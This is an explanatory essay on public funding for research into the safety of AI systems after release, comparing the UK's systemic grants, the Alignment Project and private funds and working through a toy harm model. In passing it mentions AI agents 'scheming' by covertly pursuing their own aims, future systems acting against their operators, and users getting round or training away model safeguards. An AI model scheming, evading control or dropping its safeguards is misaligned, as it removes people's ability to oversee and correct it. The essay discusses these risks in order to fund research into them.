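# Public Funding for Research on the Safety of AI Systems After Release

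## What post-deployment safety research is

Post-deployment safety research is the study of AI systems that people already use. Its subjects include how these systems fail in hospitals, workplaces and infrastructure, how people misuse them, and how the institutions around them can withstand the harm. Pre-deployment safety research aims to make a model safer, or to measure its dangers, before anyone outside the developer can use it. Governments fund both. The best documented public scheme for research on AI in use is the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set it up with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so its documents appear under both names.

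Deployment, or release, is the point at which an AI system becomes available to users outside its developer. The developer may sell it as a product, offer it through an interface for programmers, or publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model on their own machines. A hospital manager would probably use "deployment" for a later event, the day the software goes live on the wards. EU law has a separate term for each event. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or general-purpose model available in the Union, and "putting into service" as supplying a system for its first use. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, which is often not the one that built it. Months can pass between a model's release and its use on the wards. During that time,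 researchers can learn from the model's other users but have no data yet from the hospital's own patients.

### Two separate questions

Discussions of AI safety research often conflate two questions about a project: whether its evidence arises before or after release, and whether it aims to change the model or the people, organisations and infrastructure around it. Either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second, so there are four kinds of project.

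| | Change the model | Change the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence from before release** | A developer tests an unreleased model for its ability to help with cyber-attacks, and trains it to refuse | A hospital works out who will answer for decisions once more autonomous AI arrives |
| **Evidence from after release** | A developer patches a released model after users find a way round its safeguards | Researchers investigate incidents with AI so that other organisations can learn from them |

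The hospital example comes from the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a list for applicants. One suggestion is to identify who makes the decisions and carries the risks when healthcare organisations adopt AI, and to assess how that division of responsibility might respond to more capable and autonomous systems. The incident example is a real project on investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them, for which Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won one of the 20 grants in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The AI Act calls the work behind the patch "post-market monitoring", which covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience of its system in use to find out what it must correct.

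In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) trace harm from AI through five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a developer builds a general-purpose model, which then becomes available to a cybercriminal. The criminal uses it to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient. The initial harm occurs when someone at an arms manufacturer falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's systems. The impact follows when the criminal sells the stolen information to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses.

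Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act on development or diffusion, such as training the model to refuse, "capability-modifying". Measures that act later in the chain are adaptation, which takes as given what AI can do and who has it. The company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, teach staff to recognise phishing, let very few people open the most sensitive files, or plant false documents among the real ones to make the theft less valuable. Bernardi and colleagues compare the split to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that comes anyway. They add that adaptation can be reactive or proactive, so a society can begin it before any harm has occurred. Work on the surroundings therefore appears in both rows of the table.

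Access controls are hard to classify. Banning an abusive customer does not change the model, but Bernardi and colleagues count the ban as capability-modifying because it changes who has the capability. It seems best to follow them and group access controls with changes to the model, since the developer operates these controls and a hospital or a school cannot.

### Model safety and systemic AI safety

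The AI Safety Institute (AISI) drew a similar distinction for its grants. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, its answers to applicants' questions, it describes model safety as work that "seeks to make the models themselves safer", for example by evaluating harmful capabilities and developing technical mitigations. Systemic AI safety tries to protect societies and their key infrastructure from the present and future risks of AI deployment.

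AISI, the funder, uses misinformation as its example. It ruled out research on fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to make a model's output more factual, which it called model-focused, but invited research on how to build users' trust in genuine digital content even where AI output is often unreliable. Because the trust project assumes an unreliable model, it would still be useful if every attempt at better fine-tuning failed, or if one developer succeeded and its competitors did not make the effort. The UK government's announcement of the programme, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, gave the similar example of curbing fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them instead of on the models that generate them.

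The same distinction applies to cyber-attacks. When the AI Security Institute introduced the programme to applicants, it contrasted testing a model's ability to support an attack with studying how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to one. Researchers would also look for ways to reduce that vulnerability, including using frontier AI (the most advanced models) for defence.

The line helps a funder sort applications, but it is not sharp. Provenance tags, labels that record where a piece of content came from, fall on both sides. Bernardi and colleagues mention them once as a safeguard that a developer can add when it keeps a model behind its own interface, and again as a way for society to defend against election manipulation. Both descriptions are correct, because the tags only help if someone attaches them, which a developer may do, and if platforms and readers then check for them.

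The boundary is also unclear in AISI's own awards. One theme among the winners is improving "AI decision theory" so that AI systems make safer and more aligned choices, which sounds much like model safety. This presumably refers to the University of Oxford project "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". AISI appears to have funded work that its guidance had ruled out, but titles and one-line descriptions are thin evidence, and the project itself may differ from what they suggest.

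"Systemic" research, as Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) uses the term, overlaps heavily with post-deployment research but is not the same thing. Much of what researchers can learn about AI in schools, banks or hospitals comes from systems already in use there. But a hospital that sorts out its lines of responsibility before a more autonomous system is released is also doing systemic work. AISI wanted research of this sort. In its first guidance, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), it proposed to start the programme "now before more advanced AI models are developed and deployed", and in later answers to applicants it asked for studies of how societal systems might prove vulnerable over the next two to five years. Patching a released model using evidence from real users counts as post-deployment research, but it was out of scope under AISI's rules because the developer changes only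 the model.

The hospital's preparations are not pre-deployment safety research either, because the hospital is not testing the model or making it safer. A funder that defines its programme by date alone can exclude such projects without noticing.

### "Systemic risk" in EU law and in finance

In the EU's AI Act, systemic risk is a legal category for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's text defines it as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model. Under *Article 51*, which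 the European Commission reproduces as of 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision.

A project can easily fall under the UK's term but not the EU's category, or the reverse, because the EU starts from the model and the UK starts from the society around it. AISI's examples include the risk that AI adoption causes several transport systems to fail at the same time, and they mention traffic prediction as an existing use. A traffic-prediction program may be far below the EU's threshold. Conversely, testing whether a model above the threshold could help someone build a weapon concerns systemic risk in the EU's sense but only model safety in the UK's. Both terms relate to frontier AI, which AISI named as the source of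 the challenges it wanted applicants to study. The EU's category also leaves room for evidence from use. *Recital 111*, a passage explaining the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities could become clearer after it reaches the market.

Financial regulators use "systemic" in a third sense. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board gave the G20's finance ministers a definition of systemic risk as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* quotes part of the definition, and *Systemic Risk*, a glossary entry from IADI, the international association of deposit insurers, gives it in full. The definition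 in *systemic risk*, an entry in the handbook of the FCA, the UK financial regulator, is close to this. Such risks need not involve AI, but they can. The *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU's monitor of financial stability, announced a December 2025 assessment by the board's scientific advisers of whether features of AI create or amplify them. AISI's examples include large-scale coordinated failures of AI tools in financial services, which could meet both the financial definition and the UK funder's.

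### Where the field comes from

AISI told applicants that its subject draws on sociotechnical research, which studies technology together with the people and institutions that use it, and that it is related to safety science in engineering.

For the sociotechnical side it cited *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind. The paper describes evaluation at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Misinformation again serves as the example. A capability test can show whether a model tends to produce false statements. Finding out whether anyone believes them requires a study of human interaction, because belief depends on who uses the system and on how clearly the application labels synthetic content. The systemic impact layer covers damage to public trust in shared media,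 which also depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers. The layers have no order in time. Direct effects on society may stay unknown until after release, but forecasts and comparable technologies can give an early indication. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations known to them and their reviewers up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and studies of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. That count is three years old and was never complete, so it is better evidence of the field's early state than of its current one.

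The idea that safety belongs to a whole system and emerges from how its parts interact comes from safety engineering. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes it from the engineer Nancy Leveson, along with her lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". One of his cases is the crash of a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway, and the Tesla driver died. US accident investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers and found that the automation could not recognise the crossing lorry. They also found that the design let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer had warned against. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the same lessons to the International AI Safety Report. It welcomes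 the report's mention of system safety but criticises the technical understanding of safety that dominates the discussion.

This tradition fits AISI's scheme less well than the citation suggests. Dobbe holds that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, which supports funding work on what surrounds the model. But an engineer studying the Florida crash would want to be free to change the vision system, the driver monitoring, or both, depending on which removed the hazard. A funder that refuses all work on the model limits that choice.

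### The UK programme in outline

- 22 May 2024: Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced grants of up to £8.5 million in total at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting that the UK hosted with South Korea.
- 15 October 2024: AISI opened the first phase, worth £4 million, and invited applications by 26 November. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the aim at around 20 projects with up to £200,000 each.
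- 5 February 2025: The granting period was due to begin, according to the timetable in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*.
- 14 February 2025: The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.
- After the change of name: The institute announced 20 awards, for work over the following 12 months. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing AI safety and security through grant funding and collaborations* describes the programme as the first grant scheme that the institute had delivered.

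## Deciding what public money should fund, before and after release

The companies that develop frontier AI can afford a great deal of safety research, so a government that spends tax revenue on it needs a reason. The usual case has four premises:

- People who neither build nor buy an AI system bear part of the harm from it.
- No single developer can observe everything that its model affects.
- Safety findings help many organisations that did not pay for them.
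- Some of the research has to come from people who do not answer to the developers.

Each premise faces an objection, and most of the premises are easier to defend for research on AI in use than for research on the models.

### Harm to outsiders

On 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes the episode. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* credits the discovery to Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif, who said that OpenAI's systems had helped. The discovery was probably worth having, since an attacker might have found the same flaws. But organisations that may never have bought anything from OpenAI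 bore the cost of the shutdown and the repairs, which economists call an externality. A company that does not pay for a harm will fund less research into preventing it than society would want, and it has the least reason to study how outsiders could protect themselves.

Even if developers should pay for this research, a government can still run it as a public programme. If a company imposes a cost on others, the government can charge the company, through a levy or through liability in court, and fund the programme with the proceeds. A levy only settles where the money comes from, so somebody still has to choose the projects. If the company that pays also chooses, research on outsiders' problems will come last again.

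Collecting the money from developers is also difficult. A developer may be in another country, or it may have published its model's weights and have no customers to charge. When several companies' systems fail together, it may be impossible to work out each company's share. Liability is also slow, and a hospital needs its procedures before an accident happens. Until a levy exists, much of this research will in practice go undone unless taxes pay for it.

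A subtler version of the objection is that developers may put less effort into making good models if the state pays to protect hospitals from bad ones. This seems a real danger where a grant funds tests that a developer would otherwise have had to run on its own product. The danger is much smaller where the grant funds a hospital's procedures, which the developer could not have changed.

### What one developer can see

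A developer can inspect its own model and the records of its own customers, but it usually cannot see the rival product that a hospital runs alongside its own, or how often nurses override either one. Several of the AI Security Institute's 20 systemic grants concern such problems. A University of Leeds team is studying how AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, make decisions and cooperate in telecoms. A team at the Alan Turing Institute is studying AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and the risk of public disorder. This disinformation could come from any company's model and spread on any platform.

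Developers make the same point. When OpenAI gave money to a UK research fund in February 2026, it said that making advanced AI safe and beneficial "cannot be achieved by any single organisation", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. TechRadar quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling for "a society-wide response" to threats that no company can sufficiently mitigate alone. These statements are weak evidence, since an AI company has an interest in sharing the burden. But the premise holds without them, because a bank that buys AI systems from three suppliers may run a combination that none of them has tested.

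Public grants are useful even where the law already makes companies monitor their products. The post-market monitoring required by the EU's AI Act must include, where relevant, an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems, so it should catch some of the failures that arise in combination. But its purpose is to help the provider find what to correct in its own product, and a hospital waiting for a correction also needs to know how to carry on in the meantime. The monitoring records would be excellent data for researchers, so the requirement makes grants more useful.

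A university team with £200,000 and no access to a hospital sees even less of how an AI system behaves there than the developer does. The argument that public money should cover what developers cannot see is therefore strongest for projects with access to the places where the systems are used. One of the systemic grants, on safe AI in high-hazard environments, went to a team that includes the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

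### Findings that anyone can use

Companies tend to underpay for public goods, which is a standard reason for states to fund research of any kind. Economists call published research findings a public good because one user's benefit takes nothing away from another's and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. For example, if a company pays to find out why radiographers gradually stop checking an AI tool's output, its competitors benefit for free when it publishes the answer, but most hospitals never hear of the answer if it doesn't.

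The terms of a grant can ensure that findings become public. Under the AI Safety Institute's rules for its systemic grants, recipients keep the intellectual property, but they must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn and must release any software under an open-source licence. Publication does not suit every project. A list of weaknesses in a power station's software would help attackers as much as operators, so a government that wants one would do better to commission it under contract and keep it secret.

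One objection to public funding is that grants replace private money. If a company or charity would have paid for a project anyway, the grant saves the donor money and adds no research. The research that a grant does add is called additionality, and the less of it there is, the more each piece of new research costs the fund. If a quarter of a £4 million programme goes to projects that would have happened anyway, the programme buys £3 million of new research, so each £1 of new research costs £1.33.

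AISI has tried to screen for this. *Grants*, the AI Security Institute's overview of its schemes, says that the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, seeks research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants know whether this is true, but they have a strong incentive to say it is. Another approach is to look for researchers whom donors have missed. One stated aim of the systemic grants was to fund groups that the AI Safety Institute was barely aware of or had underestimated.

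More than 300 applicants competed for the 20 systemic grants, which is some evidence that private money has not met the demand. But some of the rejected applicants may have found funding elsewhere. The record of what private donors have funded is more informative.

### The AI Safety Fund

The main private alternative to a public scheme is the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The developers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The philanthropic backers included Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each.

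Most of the 11 projects test or monitor models. Apollo Research is building monitors for "scheming", in which an AI agent covertly pursues aims of its own. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate computers. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. A few projects are closer to society's defences, though no project title mentions a hospital, a school or a court. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats that mimic proteins, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

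The projects' subjects partly reflect the fund's calls for proposals, which covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content. Donors whose money comes largely from AI developers thus asked mostly for research that developers can use. Eleven projects are a small sample, but they suggest that a public grant for research in hospitals or courts displaces little private money, while a grant for another set of model evaluations is more likely to pay for something a developer would have funded.

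The fund also shows how a private scheme can change course. The Meridian Institute, which first managed it, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over managing the fund directly. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. Governments also cut research budgets, but the minister responsible has to answer for the cut in Parliament.

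Public schemes can also attract private money. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by AISI, started in July 2025 with over £15 million from public, corporate and philanthropic funders. By February 2026 it had gained new partners and a further £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In a statement reported by Business Today, OpenAI said its contribution simply lets the fund support more of the projects it has already vetted. If so, the money paid for extra research. It may still have come at the expense of another fund, since Schmidt Sciences, for one, backs both this scheme and the AI Safety Fund.

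### Independence

"Independent research" can mean research that follows ideas a developer would not have pursued, or research by people with no stake in the result. OpenAI has argued for the first kind, saying that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a similar case for independent teams that test different assumptions.

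A developer can pay for that kind of independence, but not so easily for researchers with no stake in the result. Anyone competent can check a mathematical proof, whoever funded it. But a study of whether a product endangers patients depends on many small judgements about which wards to visit and which errors to count, and readers will trust it less if the product's maker paid for it. So this premise, too, applies more strongly to research on AI in use.

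A government also has a stake in the findings. In the same release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described trust as one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption, which his department wants to increase. Research concluding that hospitals should slow their adoption of AI would be unwelcome there. Public money removes one conflict of interest but can introduce another, so it matters which public body runs the fund.

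Together, the premises make a stronger case for publicly funding research on AI in hospitals, workplaces and infrastructure than research on the models themselves. Developers have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions, and private donors already pay for some research on models. Yet the UK-led schemes have put £27 million into alignment, part of it private money, and £4 million into the first systemic safety grants.

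### The Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows people's intentions, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the Alignment Project's two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt to, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

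| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| **Object of study** | The societal systems and infrastructure into which organisations deploy AI | The behaviour of advanced AI systems, and ways to control it |
| **Disciplines** | Health, law, transport, workplace studies and computing | Mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and computing |
| **Evidence** | Incidents, studies of people at work, trials of interventions | Proofs, theoretical models, experiments on AI systems |
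| **Award** | Up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects | £50,000 to £1 million for each of about 60 projects, with a mean near £450,000 |
| **Access needed** | Organisations that use AI, their staff and their records | AI models and computing power |
| **Measure of success** | Promising directions for larger grants, and a shared understanding of the field | The outcomes agreed for each project |

The entries on evidence and access are generalisations from project titles and descriptions, and individual projects differ. The mean of £450,000 is £27 million divided by 60. It could be too high, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute described the £27 million as the total funding available, with another round planned. But according to its later programme website, *The Alignment Project*, over £27 million went to over 60 projects in the first round.

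Some of these differences follow from the subject being studied. A team cannot study how a high-hazard plant copes with AI unless a plant lets it in. Alignment work has different needs. In one funded project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. The AI Security Institute notes that current optimisers can give good results, but that developers cannot easily tell in advance which of many possible models training will produce. The Stanford method is meant to behave according to a known probability distribution, so that developers could better predict the result. The team needs computing power to test the method at a meaningful scale, but it does not need access to a site such as a hospital.

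The size of the awards looks much more like a choice. AISI's Challenge Fund also caps its grants at £200,000, and My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists alignment and control among its subjects, along with societal resilience, so the same funder has offered small grants for alignment research too. The systemic grants were small because AISI designed them as an exploratory phase, with larger awards to come. Some alignment experiments are expensive because of the computing they need, but a study that followed ten hospitals for three years could easily cost more than the salary of a mathematician working on alignment. A government that treated £200,000 as the normal cost of societal research would end up funding a lot of pilot studies.

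Where applicants must be based is another administrative choice, though the research subject has some influence. The systemic grants required a project leader in the UK and let up to 30% of the money go to international partners. The Alignment Project accepted applications from anywhere, and its winners come from eight countries. The subject can explain some of this difference, because a study of British hospitals needs British hosts and a proof's validity does not depend on where it was written. But the Challenge Fund, which also covers societal resilience, is open to researchers worldwide, so the subject does not determine the rule.

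The Alignment Project provides cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, and *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), a notice for applicants, promised computing resources where needed.

To assess the systemic grants, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) mainly wanted to know whether the programme as a whole had found directions worth more money and had brought a field together. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, each Alignment Project team instead submits a final report, which staff check against the outcomes agreed at the start. AISI could have used either test for either scheme. Neither measures harm avoided, which would be very difficult to do for any project of a year or two.

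The Alignment Project also covers some systems in use. Its criteria for applicants mention research on safe "development and/or deployment", and its question about stopping harmful actions applies equally to systems in use and in the laboratory. One of its awards went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues. They are using mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to work out institutions and "rules of the game" around deployed AI systems. The project includes modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. It also studies memory, because developers can choose whether a system remembers or forgets.

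That work would also fit among the systemic grants. Likewise, an Oxford team won a systemic grant for work on evaluating and certifying AI agents that operate computers, which could fit in a programme on models. So the labels "before release" for the Alignment Project and "after release" for the systemic grants are only roughly right.

### A worked allocation

A toy calculation shows what the best split between models and their surroundings depends on. Take expected harm as the product of four factors:

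*expected harm = hazard × safeguard failure × defence failure × loss*

The hazard is the number of dangerous events in a year, such as attempts to use a model in a cyber-attack. Safeguard failure is the share of attempts that get past the model's protections, and defence failure is the share of those that also get past everybody else's. Loss is the damage from each successful attempt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 attempts a year, a safeguard failure rate of 20%, a defence failure rate of 50% and a loss of one unit. Multiplying these gives an expected harm of 100 units a year.

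If research halves the safeguard failure rate from 20% to 10%, 50 units remain. Halving the defence failure rate from 50% to 25% also leaves 50, and halving both leaves 25. Because a halving is worth the same on either side, the choice of which to fund depends on how much the next halving would cost on each.

Suppose the first halving from either safeguards or defences costs £1 million and the second from the same source costs £3 million, because researchers solve the easy problems first. A funder that spends everything on safeguards pays £4 million to get from 100 units to 25. A funder that buys one halving from each gets to 25 for £2 million. Rising costs therefore favour a split, although not necessarily an equal one. If developers have already paid for the cheap improvements to their own safeguards, the public funder's next million may achieve more if spent on defences.

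Research also reduces harm only when someone acts on it, and this is easier for research on models, because one company can update its model for every customer at once, while hospitals change one at a time. If a new safeguard halves the failure rate and one developer whose products account for 40% of the harm adopts it, expected harm falls from 100 to 80. If a new hospital procedure halves defence failure and all the harm passes through hospitals, but only a tenth of them adopt it, expected harm falls only to 95. A funder of societal research that pays for studies but does nothing to promote adoption may get very little for its money.

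The formula's rate of defence failure covers only attackers who have already beaten the model's safeguards, and they are probably more skilful than average. If so, exercises against average attackers would make society's defences look better than they are. Good backups or a practised manual procedure can also halve the loss from successful attacks, so research on the surroundings can reduce two of the four factors, defence failure and loss.

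### When the weights are public

Openly released weights reduce the benefit of better safeguards. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies or ban a user, and anyone who holds them can train away the model's refusals. Suppose half of the 100 units of harm comes through such models. Halving safeguard failure on closed models, which stay on the developer's own servers, reduces only the other 50 units, so 75 remain in total. Society's defences work whichever model the attacker used, so halving defence failure still leaves 50. Doing both leaves 37.5. In general, if a share *p* of the harm comes through open models, halving safeguard failure on the closed ones leaves 50 + 50*p* units, which is the full 100 when *p* = 1.

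Nobody has measured *p*, but there is evidence on how quickly open models catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards on a closed model can therefore give people some months to prepare, at least for cyber-attacks.

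The gap of four to seven months between a closed model's release and the appearance of an open equivalent is short by the standards of research funding. If the gap stays the same, a 12-month grant that begins the day a closed model is released will end five to eight months after an open equivalent appears. A funder that wants defences ready in time would have to commission work on capabilities that do not exist yet, or pay for much quicker projects.

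Model research is still useful for open models, but it needs to be done before publication, while tests can inform the decision to publish and the developer can change what the model learns in training. After publication, the developer can offer a safer version, but nobody has to use it.

### The disagreement over the balance

Few people argue for spending all public money on work before release or all of it on work after. Bernardi and colleagues argue for societal adaptation alongside work on models, and Dobbe, who argues from safety engineering, also allows for changing the model. The AI Safety Institute started its systemic grants because it believes the risks depend on both the models and the systems and infrastructure in which they operate.

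Some politicians have moved in this direction. In October 2026 Narayan argued for a "whole-society approach to resilience", according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. He was announcing the extension of two pilots that had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities across government systems. It is unclear how many of these an attacker would have used, but the result suggests that some defences can be improved now, without a breakthrough.

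The case for working on the model is based on systems more capable than today's. The AI Security Institute warns that without advances in alignment, future systems may operate in ways that people "cannot fully understand or control". In the formula, a system that acts against its operators and outmatches them could push the defence failure rate close to 100%. Improving a hospital's procedures would hardly lower that rate, leaving safeguards as almost the only factor to work on. David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister, wanted safety "baked into" AI from the start, which would also spare every school and hospital the cost of defending itself separately.

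People disagree about what to fund partly because they make different predictions about how well society's defences would hold against much stronger AI. Someone who thinks the defences would mostly hold should spend the next pound on protecting hospitals, banks and networks, particularly if open models stay close behind the leading ones. Someone who expects the defences to collapse should spend it on alignment research, provided they also expect the leading developers to adopt the results. That condition is demanding, because a single careless developer could undo much of the benefit.

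The AI Safety Institute favoured investing in both and called them interconnected fronts, which is sensible but leaves open how much each should receive. Private donors may change the split without anyone deciding that they should. OpenAI called "AI resilience" essential in the statement accompanying its gift, but the £5.6 million went to alignment. A government that wants a particular split should first count private funding, then decide where its own money would add most.

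### Budgets and the October 2026 package

AISI's parent department, DSIT, had planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the four years after that. The first phase of the systemic grants cost £4 million, about 6% of the 2025/26 budget.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced a further £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the purpose as testing and research, including testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. It earmarks none of the money for external grants and does not give a spending period. Spread evenly over the four years to 2029/30, the £120 million would add £30 million a year to the planned £60 million. AFP's report describes AISI as a body that tests the most powerful models before release, so much of the increase may go to pre-release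 testing in its own laboratories.

The rest of the package is more concerned with society's defences.

| Recipient | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **National AI Biosecurity Initiative** | £165 million | A £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| **AI Security Institute** | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
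| **National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre** | £70 million | Finding cyber vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| **National Cyber Shield** | £60 million | Cyber defence with AI agents, including a £25 million challenge fund |
| **National Agentic Security Unit** | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |
| **AI Economics Institute** | £23 million over three years | Research on productivity, growth, jobs and living standards |

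The four largest items add up to £415 million, the same total for AI security given in *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. The information on the agentic security unit comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

Judged by the two grant schemes alone, the UK strongly favours work on models. The autumn package, however, gives £335 million to biosecurity, cyber defence and the investigation of rogue agents, and £120 million to AISI. Most of the £335 million appears to pay for laboratories and operations, which may reduce harm a good deal without helping to explain why AI fails in a clinic or a classroom.

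Some of the new money will go to outside organisations. The £25 million challenge fund is for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. A government procurement scheme also gets more money to buy solutions in health and care and in AI security, assurance and safe adoption. The Treasury puts the increase at £60 million and techUK at £80 million. Both schemes pay mainly for products, so neither would probably suit a university team studying how hospital staff use AI.

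The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the more likely source of funding for that team. It considers another programme like the Alignment Project unlikely in 2026 but expects to run more academic grants. No earmark within the £120 million has been announced, so the share for outside researchers is apparently still undecided.

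## Choosing the public body that runs the fund

The new £120 million will go to AISI, which is part of a department that wants British organisations to adopt more AI. That creates a risk of policy capture, where a government's aims determine what researchers study or which findings get attention. Moving the fund further from ministers reduces the risk, but the results may then never reach the officials who could act on them.

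A government has to decide who sets a fund's priorities, who ranks the proposals and who makes the final decision. There are four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sets priorities | Ranks proposals | Has the last word | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety institute alone** | Institute | Institute staff and people they invite | Institute | Policy capture |
| **Safety institute with a research council's peer review** | Institute | Outside reviewers | Institute | Unclear responsibility |
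| **Research council acting independently** | Council and the researchers who apply | Outside reviewers | Council | Slow review, weak links to government |
| **Outside organisation with public money** | The organisation, under an agreement with government | Its own advisers and outside experts | The organisation | A small circle of insiders, weak links to government |

Real funds do not always fit one row. The Alignment Project is AISI's own scheme, but companies, charities and other governments help pay for it and may take part in the scoring.

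### The UK's split between AISI and UKRI

For the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) chose the subject and two parts of UKRI ran the competition: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. They organised the peer review, using assessors from outside both AISI and UKRI, and administered the awards. AISI kept the final decision and told applicants that it would follow an expert panel's recommendations and choose "in line with the programme's objectives".

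Splitting the work between AISI and UKRI made sense in 2024. AISI had never run a grant scheme, but it was closer to the officials who might use the results. UKRI already had reviewers, a way of paying universities and standard terms that their finance offices knew. Programme officers from both bodies were to keep in regular contact with the grant winners, so the link to government did not depend on final reports.

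AISI's power to make the final decision is the weak point, because the institute can reject a proposal that the panel rated highly. It may have a good reason to do so. A panel that marks proposals one at a time may recommend five good projects on deepfakes and none on hospitals, so somebody has to consider the proposals together. But the institute could also reject a project because its findings might embarrass a minister. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the funder publishes how often it departed from the panel's advice and why, which would take about a page for 20 awards.

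Sharing the work also makes mistakes hard to trace. The Oxford project on AI decision theory seems to fall outside AISI's rules. The reviewers may have missed this, or AISI may have wanted the project anyway.

The choice of council also affects how proposals are judged. EPSRC covers engineering and the physical sciences, while other UKRI councils cover medicine and economic and social research. If most reviewers are engineers, a proposal to spend six months watching nurses use an AI tool could score worse than it deserves. The winners included projects on health, law and workplaces, so the problem was probably not severe. Still, a fund for research on AI in use should borrow its reviewers from a council experienced in fieldwork.

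### Speed

Letting the institute decide alone may appeal to officials in a hurry. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with its Challenge Fund. It promises an answer to the short first application within two to four weeks. Applicants then spend about two weeks improving the proposal with a member of its staff, and AISI decides within four weeks of the full application.

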